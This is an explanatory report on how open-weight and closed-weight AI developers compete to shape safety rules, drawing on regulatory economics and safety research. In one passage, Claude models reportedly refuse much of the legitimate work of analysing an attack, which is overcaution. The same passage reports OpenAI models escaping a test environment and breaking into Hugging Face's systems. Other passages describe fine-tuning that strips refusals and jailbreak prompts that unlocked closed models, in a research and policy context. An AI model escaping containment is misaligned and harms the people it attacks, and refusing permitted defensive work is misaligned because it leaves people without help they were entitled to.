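# How open-weight and closed-weight AI developers compete to shape safety rules

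## Open and closed weights, and the rules in dispute

A finished AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers produce the weights through training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. Some developers then put the file on the internet for anyone to download, while others keep it on servers they control and sell access. This choice was once mainly commercial and scientific. It became political when governments began drafting safety rules for AI, because a rule that one kind of developer can meet easily may be close to impossible for the other. Companies now lobby over those rules alone and in groups, as in the July 2026 open letter defending open models.

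Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters private, and people can use the model only through the developer's service, either by typing into a chatbot or by sending requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Every request passes through computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. An open-weight model can run on the user's own computers without an internet connection. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop machines.

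### What publication changes

A developer cannot take back published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the old one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which the company could not roll back in the same way. Hosting sites can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but copies on private disks survive. The developer of a closed model can patch it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

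Open weights also weaken safeguards. Anyone running the weights can leave out safeguards that sit outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights themselves, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, can undo it. Researchers have tried to make models resist this, but fewer than 100 examples can reverse their techniques, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Fine-tuning can also erode safety training by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes cases where this happened when developers used ordinary, harmless datasets. Users can trick closed models with adversarial prompts too, and some companies sell fine-tuning of them as a service, but the developer can monitor that use and respond.

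A developer that releases its model's weights also gives up the ability to monitor how the model is used. A company that serves its own model can check who its customers are and look for signs of misuse. It can also update filters, revoke access or shut the system down, measures listed in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). After an open release, the developer may not know who is using the model or for what, and outside researchers have trouble finding out.

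Most of the benefits come from the same lack of control. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, look for its flaws and publish them. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best then available. Hospitals or law firms can run a model without sending confidential data to a third party. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, adds that groups that can't afford to train their own model can adapt an existing one to minority languages or specialised work.

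The same report distinguishes seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first, the company keeps the model for internal use. At the next three, outsiders can use it through a single application, through an API, or through an API that also permits fine-tuning. At the fifth, they can download the weights. The sixth adds training data and code under a restrictive licence, and the seventh provides all of these with no restrictions on use. Many companies call their releases "open source", a term that in software implies much more than weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

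Licences also vary, even within one company. Meta released its small Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*), but attached limited commercial terms to the much larger Muse Spark Open. It is doubtful that such terms restrain users much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it, and concludes that regulators should care more about whether people can get the weights than about what the licence allows.

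### Who releases what

The strongest models are closed, but their lead is now small. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's account, closed models held the first four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, and open-weight models held the next four. Mozilla put the lag at about four months. A later report from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, put it at two to five months, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had said only "less than one year". Benchmarks probably overstate the open models' abilities somewhat, since Mozilla found a much wider gap on professional knowledge work, but rules about open weights now affect models near the frontier.

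Anthropic comes closest to being a purely closed-weight developer. It sells access to its Claude models through subscriptions and an API, and it has not published their weights. OpenAI makes money in much the same way, and its release list for autumn 2026 consists of new GPT-6 models and features for ChatGPT and the API. But in August 2025 it also published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, from July 2026, describes both companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, though an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness.

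Google keeps its main Gemini models closed and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, has published its own small models, called Phi. Both companies also run cloud businesses that rent out computing power and offer other companies' models. Meta's Muse Spark Open appeared in both catalogues on the day it was released. A cloud company can therefore profit from both open and closed models.

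Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and it also publishes model weights and sells API access to its models. When it released a new open-weight model in August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg.

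Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on. Its open models include the Nemotron language models and others for robotics, biology and driving. The Nemotron models come with datasets and training recipes, as Briski (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* that Nvidia and its rival AMD each posted over 200 new model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, and that many of these models were tuned to the companies' own chips. The count overstates AMD's contribution, since many of its uploads were converted versions of other developers' models.

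Mistral, a French company, is Europe's best-known open-weight developer. In October 2026 it released the weights of a trillion-parameter model, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Companies like Mistral make money by adapting models for particular customers, hosting them and building agents that carry out office tasks, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), though investors value them at far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Hugging Face hosts over three million public models, nearly all made by others, and sells services around them, so almost any limit on publishing weights would affect its business.

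The most popular open-weight models now come mostly from China: Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM series. More than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive licences, as 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, and most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. The Chinese developers also sell access to their models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of text), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed.

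An incident in July 2026 shows how entangled these companies are. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an exploit from launching one. Hugging Face then turned to a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed.

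### Three instruments

Most of the arguments about safety rules concern who comes under them, who pays for harm, and what a developer must test.

Compute thresholds determine which models a rule covers by counting the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. The threshold is the same however the developer releases the model, but the consequences of crossing it differ. A closed developer can meet continuing duties, such as tracking incidents, through the service it already runs, whereas an open developer has to do most of what it can before publication. Others may then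 train the open model further, and lawmakers have to decide whose total includes that extra computation.

Liability is legal responsibility for harm. If somebody strips the safeguards from a closed model and uses it in a crime, the developer probably has logs, had some chance to notice, and can close the account to prevent a repeat. These powers help it limit its losses, but they also make it easier to blame, since a plaintiff can ask why it didn't use them. The developer of an open model has no such logs and can't cut off access, and its exposure could grow with every copy in circulation. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many hands and several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable. A court or legislature could hold the original developer liable, or whoever modified the model, or the final user. Holding the original developer liable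 might deter open release altogether, while holding only the final user liable might leave victims without a defendant who can pay.

Evaluation requirements oblige a developer to check a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, usually before release and sometimes again later. One version of a Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic endorsed in 2026, called for independent testing every six months for catastrophic risks, with public reports. If a test after release finds a danger in a closed model, the company can restrict the model the same day. With an open-weight model, the finding can warn the public, but the developer can do little about it, so safety depends almost entirely on pre-release testing. That testing is also harder to do well, because the evaluator has to consider how the model could behave after hostile fine-tuning as well as how it behaves when it ships. OpenAI tested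 deliberately corrupted versions of gpt-oss and reported that they stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that open-weight models need a different margin of safety and that nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to them.

### Norms, frameworks and statutes

A safety norm is a shared expectation or binding rule about what a developer must do before or after releasing a model. How binding it is depends on its source.

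Voluntary norms are promises companies make about their own conduct. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, and so needed stronger safeguards for release. Meta tested Muse Spark Open against its own framework and reported that the model met the thresholds for publication. In both cases the company wrote the standard, judged the result, and could change the standard at any time. Some firms have done serious work under such frameworks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the frameworks differ a good deal in scope and thresholds, and that there is little evidence on how well companies follow them.

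A president or government agency can create an executive framework without a new law. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6, released in July 2026 after a review by the Trump administration, was the first American frontier model to go through this kind of government access process. Such arrangements can start within weeks and end as quickly. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for advanced developers, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

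Statutes are laws that a legislature passes, and they last until a legislature changes them or a court strikes them down. Examples include the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and South Korea's framework act on AI. The line between statutes and voluntary norms is not always clear. Companies choose whether to sign Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but those that do use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties apply to them whether or not they sign.

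### The safety floor

The safety floor is the least that the rules in force require of any developer able to build a dangerous model. It can move separately from the average level of safety. For example, ten companies might be able to build a model that would give real help to somebody making a biological weapon, but only nine of them have to test for this before release. If those nine double their testing, the average rises and the floor stays the same.

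For some dangers, the weakest safeguards at any company matter more than the average, because a person looking for help with an attack will choose the least guarded model that is good enough. If even one company publishes such a model's weights, that person can keep a permanent copy. Özcan and colleagues described roughly this situation in 2025, writing that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly. The average is a better guide to everyday harms such as bad medical advice, which depend on how the most widely used models behave.

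The definition applies to "any developer", so a strict American statute that leaves out foreign laboratories or exempts open models may improve the conduct of every company it covers without raising the floor. A modest rule that covers every developer can raise it. Because the floor consists of requirements, a company's careful voluntary testing does not raise it, however much good the testing does, unless the rules come to require the same of its competitors.

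## How a release strategy shapes what a company wants from regulation

A rule that applies to every AI developer costs some more than others, and the difference can matter more to a company than the cost itself. Economists worked out most of the theory behind this between 1971 and 1987, with railways, oil refiners and shops in mind. It explains much of what AI companies ask for, though some have taken positions it would not predict.

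### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) describes a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less or charge more, so the dominant firm can raise its price or take some of their customers. It gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost. In terms of customers, it gains if the margin on those it wins from the small firms exceeds its own cost of complying.

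Unlike predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss to drive others out, the tactic brings profit immediately, even if competitors stay in the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman (1987) add in *Cost-Raising Strategies* that a firm does not necessarily need market power in the classical sense to do this, which makes the idea easier to apply to AI, where several leading developers compete.

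How far the price rises depends on where else customers can go. With the dominant firm's output held fixed, the 1983 model implies

Δp = Δc ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f)]

Here Δp is the rise in price, Δc is the rise in rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity e measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and f measures how sharply rivals expand their output. Suppose s is one half, e is 1 and f is 2. A rule that adds $2 to rivals' unit cost then raises the price by $1, and the dominant firm gains if its own unit cost rises by less than $1. If customers can easily go elsewhere, e is large and the price hardly rises. So a rule on American open-weight developers would do little for American closed-weight developers if customers could switch to a Chinese model that the rule didn't cover.

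Testing duties fit this model imperfectly. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the traditional literature is about variable costs, which grow with every unit sold. A test before release is closer to a fixed cost, since the developer pays it once per model regardless of how many people use it. A fixed cost gives a company no reason to charge more for each sale, and a developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise. But the cost can change whether the developer releases a model at all. Salop and Scheffman also allow for this, since a large enough rise in average cost makes some fringe firms leave and keeps others from entering. In AI, an open developer would probably release fewer models, release them later, or keep them small enough to avoid the rule.

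### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A closed developer earns a margin of $4,000 a year on each business customer. An open developer earns $2,000 per customer, from hosting and support, and expects its next model to bring in 10,000 new customers. Lawmakers are considering a rule that would require developers to test every frontier model before release. Testing would cost the closed developer $20 million a year and the open developer $60 million, because the open developer's testers must also account for hostile fine-tuning.

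If the duty applies to both, the open developer cancels its release because the test would cost $60 million and the model would earn only $20 million. The 10,000 customers then buy from the closed developer, which earns an extra $40 million, spends $20 million on tests and gains $20 million overall.

If the law exempts open models, the closed developer still spends $20 million. Testing also delays its releases, and 2,500 of its customers leave for the open model, which costs it another $10 million.

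| Rule | Closed developer | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| No testing duty | 0 | 0 |
| Same duty for both | +$20 million | −$20 million |
| Duty with an exemption for open models | −$30 million | +$5 million |

The closed developer likes the uniform duty best, but would rather have no duty at all than one with the exemption. The open developer ranks the three in the opposite order.

The result depends on the assumptions. The closed developer needs 5,000 new customers to cover its testing bill. If 6,000 of the 10,000 went to a foreign open model outside the law, it would gain only 4,000 and lose $4 million, so it has good reason to insist that the duty also cover foreign models. If testing an open model cost $15 million instead of $60 million, the open developer would pay and release on schedule, and the closed developer would spend its $20 million for nothing, so its support for the duty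 depends on testing being harder for its competitor.

The table leaves out the tests' effect on safety. Each company's ranking of the rules would be the same whether the tests prevented a catastrophe or accomplished nothing.

### Sellers of chips and cloud services

Some companies that lobby over open weights earn little or nothing from selling models. They sell complements, products that sell better when models get cheaper. Stigler's example in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is that butter producers want the state to suppress margarine, a substitute, and encourage bread, a complement. A good open-weight model is a substitute for a closed developer's product and a complement to computing power, so a closed developer has reason to want it suppressed, while a company that sells computing power has reason to want it encouraged.

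Customers of a closed model pay for the computing and the developer's margin. When the weights are free, any number of hosting companies can run the same model and undercut one another, which shrinks the margin. Customers can then run the model more for the same money, which uses more chips.

Nvidia can therefore be expected to oppose rules that keep open models off the market, and to do so more firmly as its biggest customers design their own chips. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) makes both points about the July 2026 letter, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post on X. Nvidia need not want closed developers to fail, since OpenAI and Anthropic buy a great many chips. A rule that slowed the use of AI in general would hurt Nvidia whether it covered open or closed models.

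The prediction for Microsoft and Amazon is weaker. Both companies' cloud businesses offered the weights of Meta's Muse Spark Open when it came out (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Both would probably defend their freedom to host open models, and want legal responsibility for a model's harms to rest with its developer or user, not the company hosting it. But Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic. A restriction on open models would cost them some hosting revenue but might raise the value of those stakes. They would therefore probably favour rules that let them offer both kinds of model, but be less insistent than Nvidia. Microsoft did publish the July letter on its own website, which suggests that its cloud business, or its own open models, had some influence on its position.

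Companies that build products on other people's models have a simpler interest in keeping those models cheap. Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could put pressure on prices, "which is something we would all welcome".

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it was meant to restrain. The idea goes back largely to Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his article. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and benefit from it, and that an industry with enough political power will seek limits on new competitors rather than cash, because newcomers would share any subsidy. He wrote that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed a single new trunk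 carrier since it was created in 1938.

Stigler's study of trucks is closer to the dispute over open weights. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, officially to protect the roads. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states with better roads, as one would expect if the concern was road damage. But they were also looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where the average rail journey was longer, so that trucks took less business from the railways. Protecting the roads was a sound reason for the limits, but the railways had also shaped them. Texas and Louisiana, for example, let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could compete with the train.

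Later writers have softened the theory. An essay in ProMarket marking the article's fiftieth anniversary lists five weaknesses, beginning with overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views Conversable Economist (2022) summarises, accepts that a rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, for instance, and an established company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. Politics can also favour small firms. The 1959 oil import programme gave the smallest American refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. Stigler took this as typical, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Exemptions for small AI developers fit the same pattern.

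Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added sincere advocates to the explanation of why regulations pass. As an economist reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, Yandle had expected businesses to welcome his help in cutting them, but he found that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He compared this to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the closures shut down their legal competitors for a day. According to Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the ban passed without the moral case.

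People usually apply the story to those who want AI regulated, but it also fits those who oppose regulation. Safety researchers and closed developers both support tests that would bind open models. Academics, who have no chips to sell, join chip sellers in opposing limits on those models. One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

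A company that would profit from a rule may still be sincere in its safety argument, because the belief may have come before the business. A founder who thinks that published weights are dangerous will start a closed company, which will then benefit from a test that burdens open models. A founder who cares only about market share would lobby in the same way, so an observer can learn little about a founder's motives from the lobbying. Motives also do not determine whether the argument is correct. Researchers can measure how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, and the result does not depend on who profits from it. The same is true of Nvidia's claim that open models help those who defend computer systems.

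Better evidence comes from cases where belief and profit conflict, such as when a company backs a rule that hurts it or rejects one that would help.

### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He says the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the argument resumed in August 2026, when Sacks compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Sacks wrote that models would wait in line for approval while China imposed no such delay. Anthropic has proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, modelled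 on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. In July he had already answered the narrower accusation that he wanted open models banned. In a post on its website, Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

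His reply deals with start-ups better than with open models. An exemption for small companies does not help Meta or Alibaba, whose open models could take Anthropic's customers. The closed developer in the worked example would choose a single test for open and closed models, wherever they come from, but so would somebody who wanted to raise minimum safety standards, so the proposal fits both readings of Amodei's motives.

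Some of his other conduct is harder to explain as self-interest. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models while conceding that it would protect American AI companies from competition. He gave up fairly little by doing so, because most of the industry opposed the ban too, and controls on chips and distillation would also hold competitors back. Anthropic's warnings about its own technology may have done the company more harm. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carries a Financial Times analysis of public statements, in which about five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics said that the company had helped to bring this on itself. The models were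 offline for nearly three weeks. Axios traces the order to a dispute over how serious a security flaw was, so the warnings may have played only a small part. Even so, if Anthropic were talking about danger only to burden its rivals, this episode would have given it a reason to stop.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thinks Sacks offers a false choice. He writes that restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison only partly supports Anthropic, because a kitchen inspection burdens a small restaurant but rarely keeps it from opening, whereas a test built around closed models might prevent an open model's release.

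### Two companies that changed strategy

If release strategy determines what a company wants from regulation, a company that changes its strategy should ask for different rules. Meta and OpenAI have both changed their release strategies.

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that this did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for a company that sold access to models. Fortune (2025) recalled the remark when he began to sound more cautious about open release. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. Meta now had a model that it could "keep proprietary and charge users for access", as The Nightly's *What you need to know from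 Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* put it.

Meta's behaviour only partly fit a simple reading of the theory, which predicts that it would then have warmed to uniform testing and lost interest in defending open weights. It moved slightly towards testing. In June, when the government was pressing Meta to join its security reviews of new models, a spokesperson told reporters that the company expected to sign an agreement soon (The Next Web, 2026). But Meta was responding to pressure and had not asked for the reviews. It also continued to defend open weights, signing the July letter while its best model was still closed.

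When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing against "a rigid process and review timeline" and warning that even a month's delay could put American leadership at risk, according to AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). AFP noted that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* reports that he proposed that developers share unfinished models with the government during training, so that officials could look for security problems without delaying a release. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes a plan in which Meta's independent directors, not an outside body, would approve the company's safety criteria for releases.

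He also asked for fewer restrictions on training data and defended distillation. In a passage quoted by eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*, he wrote that it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Distillation most benefits companies trying to catch up, at the expense of those with the best models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta returned to open models partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta's position relative to its competitors explains these requests at least as well as its release strategy does.

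By October Meta was following both strategies. It launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed products, with its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, citing security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, though even that model is partly a commercial product. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that companies deploying it need a separate licence from Meta if their whole business takes in more than $20 million a month. The licence's conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether others may safely train on them. This is in tension with the principle Zuckerberg defended in August.

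OpenAI's change was smaller, so it is a weaker test of the theory. Publishing gpt-oss-120b did not change how the company made money, so the theory would predict little change in its politics. Its largest policy shift came before that release. In May 2023, chief executive Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license the most capable models. By May 2025, three months before the open release, he was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

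In July 2026 OpenAI was still warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within an unspecified national framework. Later that month it signed the letter defending open weights, after initially abstaining. The company's own open model was almost a year old by then, so it is unlikely to explain the timing. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies could offer. Officials had reviewed its GPT-5.6 before launch, and it had seen Anthropic's models go offline. A closed developer can want its open rivals tested and still not want officials to have a general power to block releases, because they could use it to block its own models.

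### What incentives leave unexplained

The theory's biggest weakness is that it can't explain why companies in the same position ask for different things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on selling access to closed models, but Axios observed that, of the three, only Anthropic refused to sign the July letter. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed different versions of the same Massachusetts safety bill, and only Anthropic's let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply.

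Founders' beliefs probably account for part of it. Amodei says he has held his views on authoritarian governments and misuse for many years, and his company has stuck to them even though this has hurt it in Washington. Reputation matters too, but it is hard to separate from belief. A reputation for caution may help Anthropic sell AI to banks and hospitals, in which case it gains commercially from supporting rules even where they burden it more than its rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic's refusal to sign fed the accusation that it was protecting its business, so a stance that helps its reputation with one audience can hurt it with another.

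Investments complicate these interests further. In July Nvidia put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Forlini reads the investment as partly a way to secure a long-term customer. A chip company that owns part of an AI developer has reason to want both cheap models and a prosperous developer. The theory does not determine which interest will prevail, and the answer may differ from one bill to the next.

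## The safety arguments on each side and the evidence for them

Much of the safety case for open weights is in the July 2026 open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), and much of the case for extra testing is in Dario Amodei's reply on Anthropic's website. The two overlap more than the public argument suggested. The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei agrees that open models widen access and give customers more control. But the signatories think that publishing weights makes it easier to develop safeguards, and that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases.

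### Safeguards after publication

Both sides generally accept that a developer can't recall published weights or monitor their use. Safeguards vary in how easily users can train them away, and one that took months and a large budget to remove would still stop most people.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how easily refusals could be removed from 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that researchers had specially hardened. They tried nine kinds of modification on each model and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance. They excluded modifications that lowered a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. Every model, hardened or not, had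 at least one modification that raised its compliance score above 0.74. The result shows that refusals are easy to remove, but not how much harm would follow, because a model can comply without giving competent help.

Developers of the largest open models have published little evidence of their own. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

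Models trained to refuse dangerous requests still have the knowledge needed to answer them, so some researchers have tried to prevent models from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and presents this as a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse. In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged this finding. Two models can give identical answers even if their parameters are arranged differently, and the arrangement affects how quickly further training changes the models. The later paper describes using few resources to reproduce the apparent resistance to further training in an unfiltered model by rearranging its parameters, and concludes that filtering itself may add little or no resistance.

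Amodei's reply points to another approach, from the research company AE Studio and Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a removable module to the model for each kind of sensitive knowledge. Training on virology text, for example, updates only the virology module. The developer can later delete that module or leave it in for trusted users. A model with four modules can therefore be set up in 16 ways after a single training run.

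Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* summarises experiments in which deleting a module was about as effective at removing dual-use knowledge as never training on it, and did not harm general performance. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge roughly as well as models trained on filtered data, which is less reassuring if the October challenge to filtering is right. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text and did not test them on real tasks. They warn that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary knowledge to separate. If the method works at scale, an open-weight developer could delete the riskiest modules before publishing a model, but vaccine researchers and security teams who relied on the open version would lose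 that knowledge too.

### Marginal risk

If a model gives instructions that anyone can find with a web search, publishing it changes little. Marginal risk is the added danger compared with what is already available:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

The result depends on what counts as already available. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the open model best at hacking. In a simulated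 attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed American models.

Kimi K3 therefore did not extend the limit of what AI could do, but it greatly expanded what people could do with an unsupervised model. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is probably the better guide to misuse, because companies that run closed models can screen requests and close accounts. But their safeguards also fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that unlocked xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. Those companies can patch the weaknesses, which remains their advantage over open-weight developers.

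Each release in a series might also pass a test of marginal risk even if the series as a whole put a dangerous ability within almost anyone's reach. Once people have downloaded GLM-5.2, it becomes part of the baseline for judging Kimi K3, which then becomes part of the baseline for the next model.

### The gap between open and closed models

A larger gap between the best closed and open models gives defenders more time. If the best closed model can find a new kind of security flaw, its developer can give selected defenders access to the model before an open model with the same ability and no effective safeguards appears.

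The research group Epoch AI, which regularly estimates the gap between open-weight and closed models, found in May 2026 that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its overall capability index. Its newest figure for hacking, dated 16 October 2026, is larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on that measure, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

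In July, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a similar estimate, a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It is hard to say whether the gap is still closing, since AISI and Epoch use different tests. Epoch's overall figure was about three months in October 2025, so by that measure the gap had not narrowed by May.

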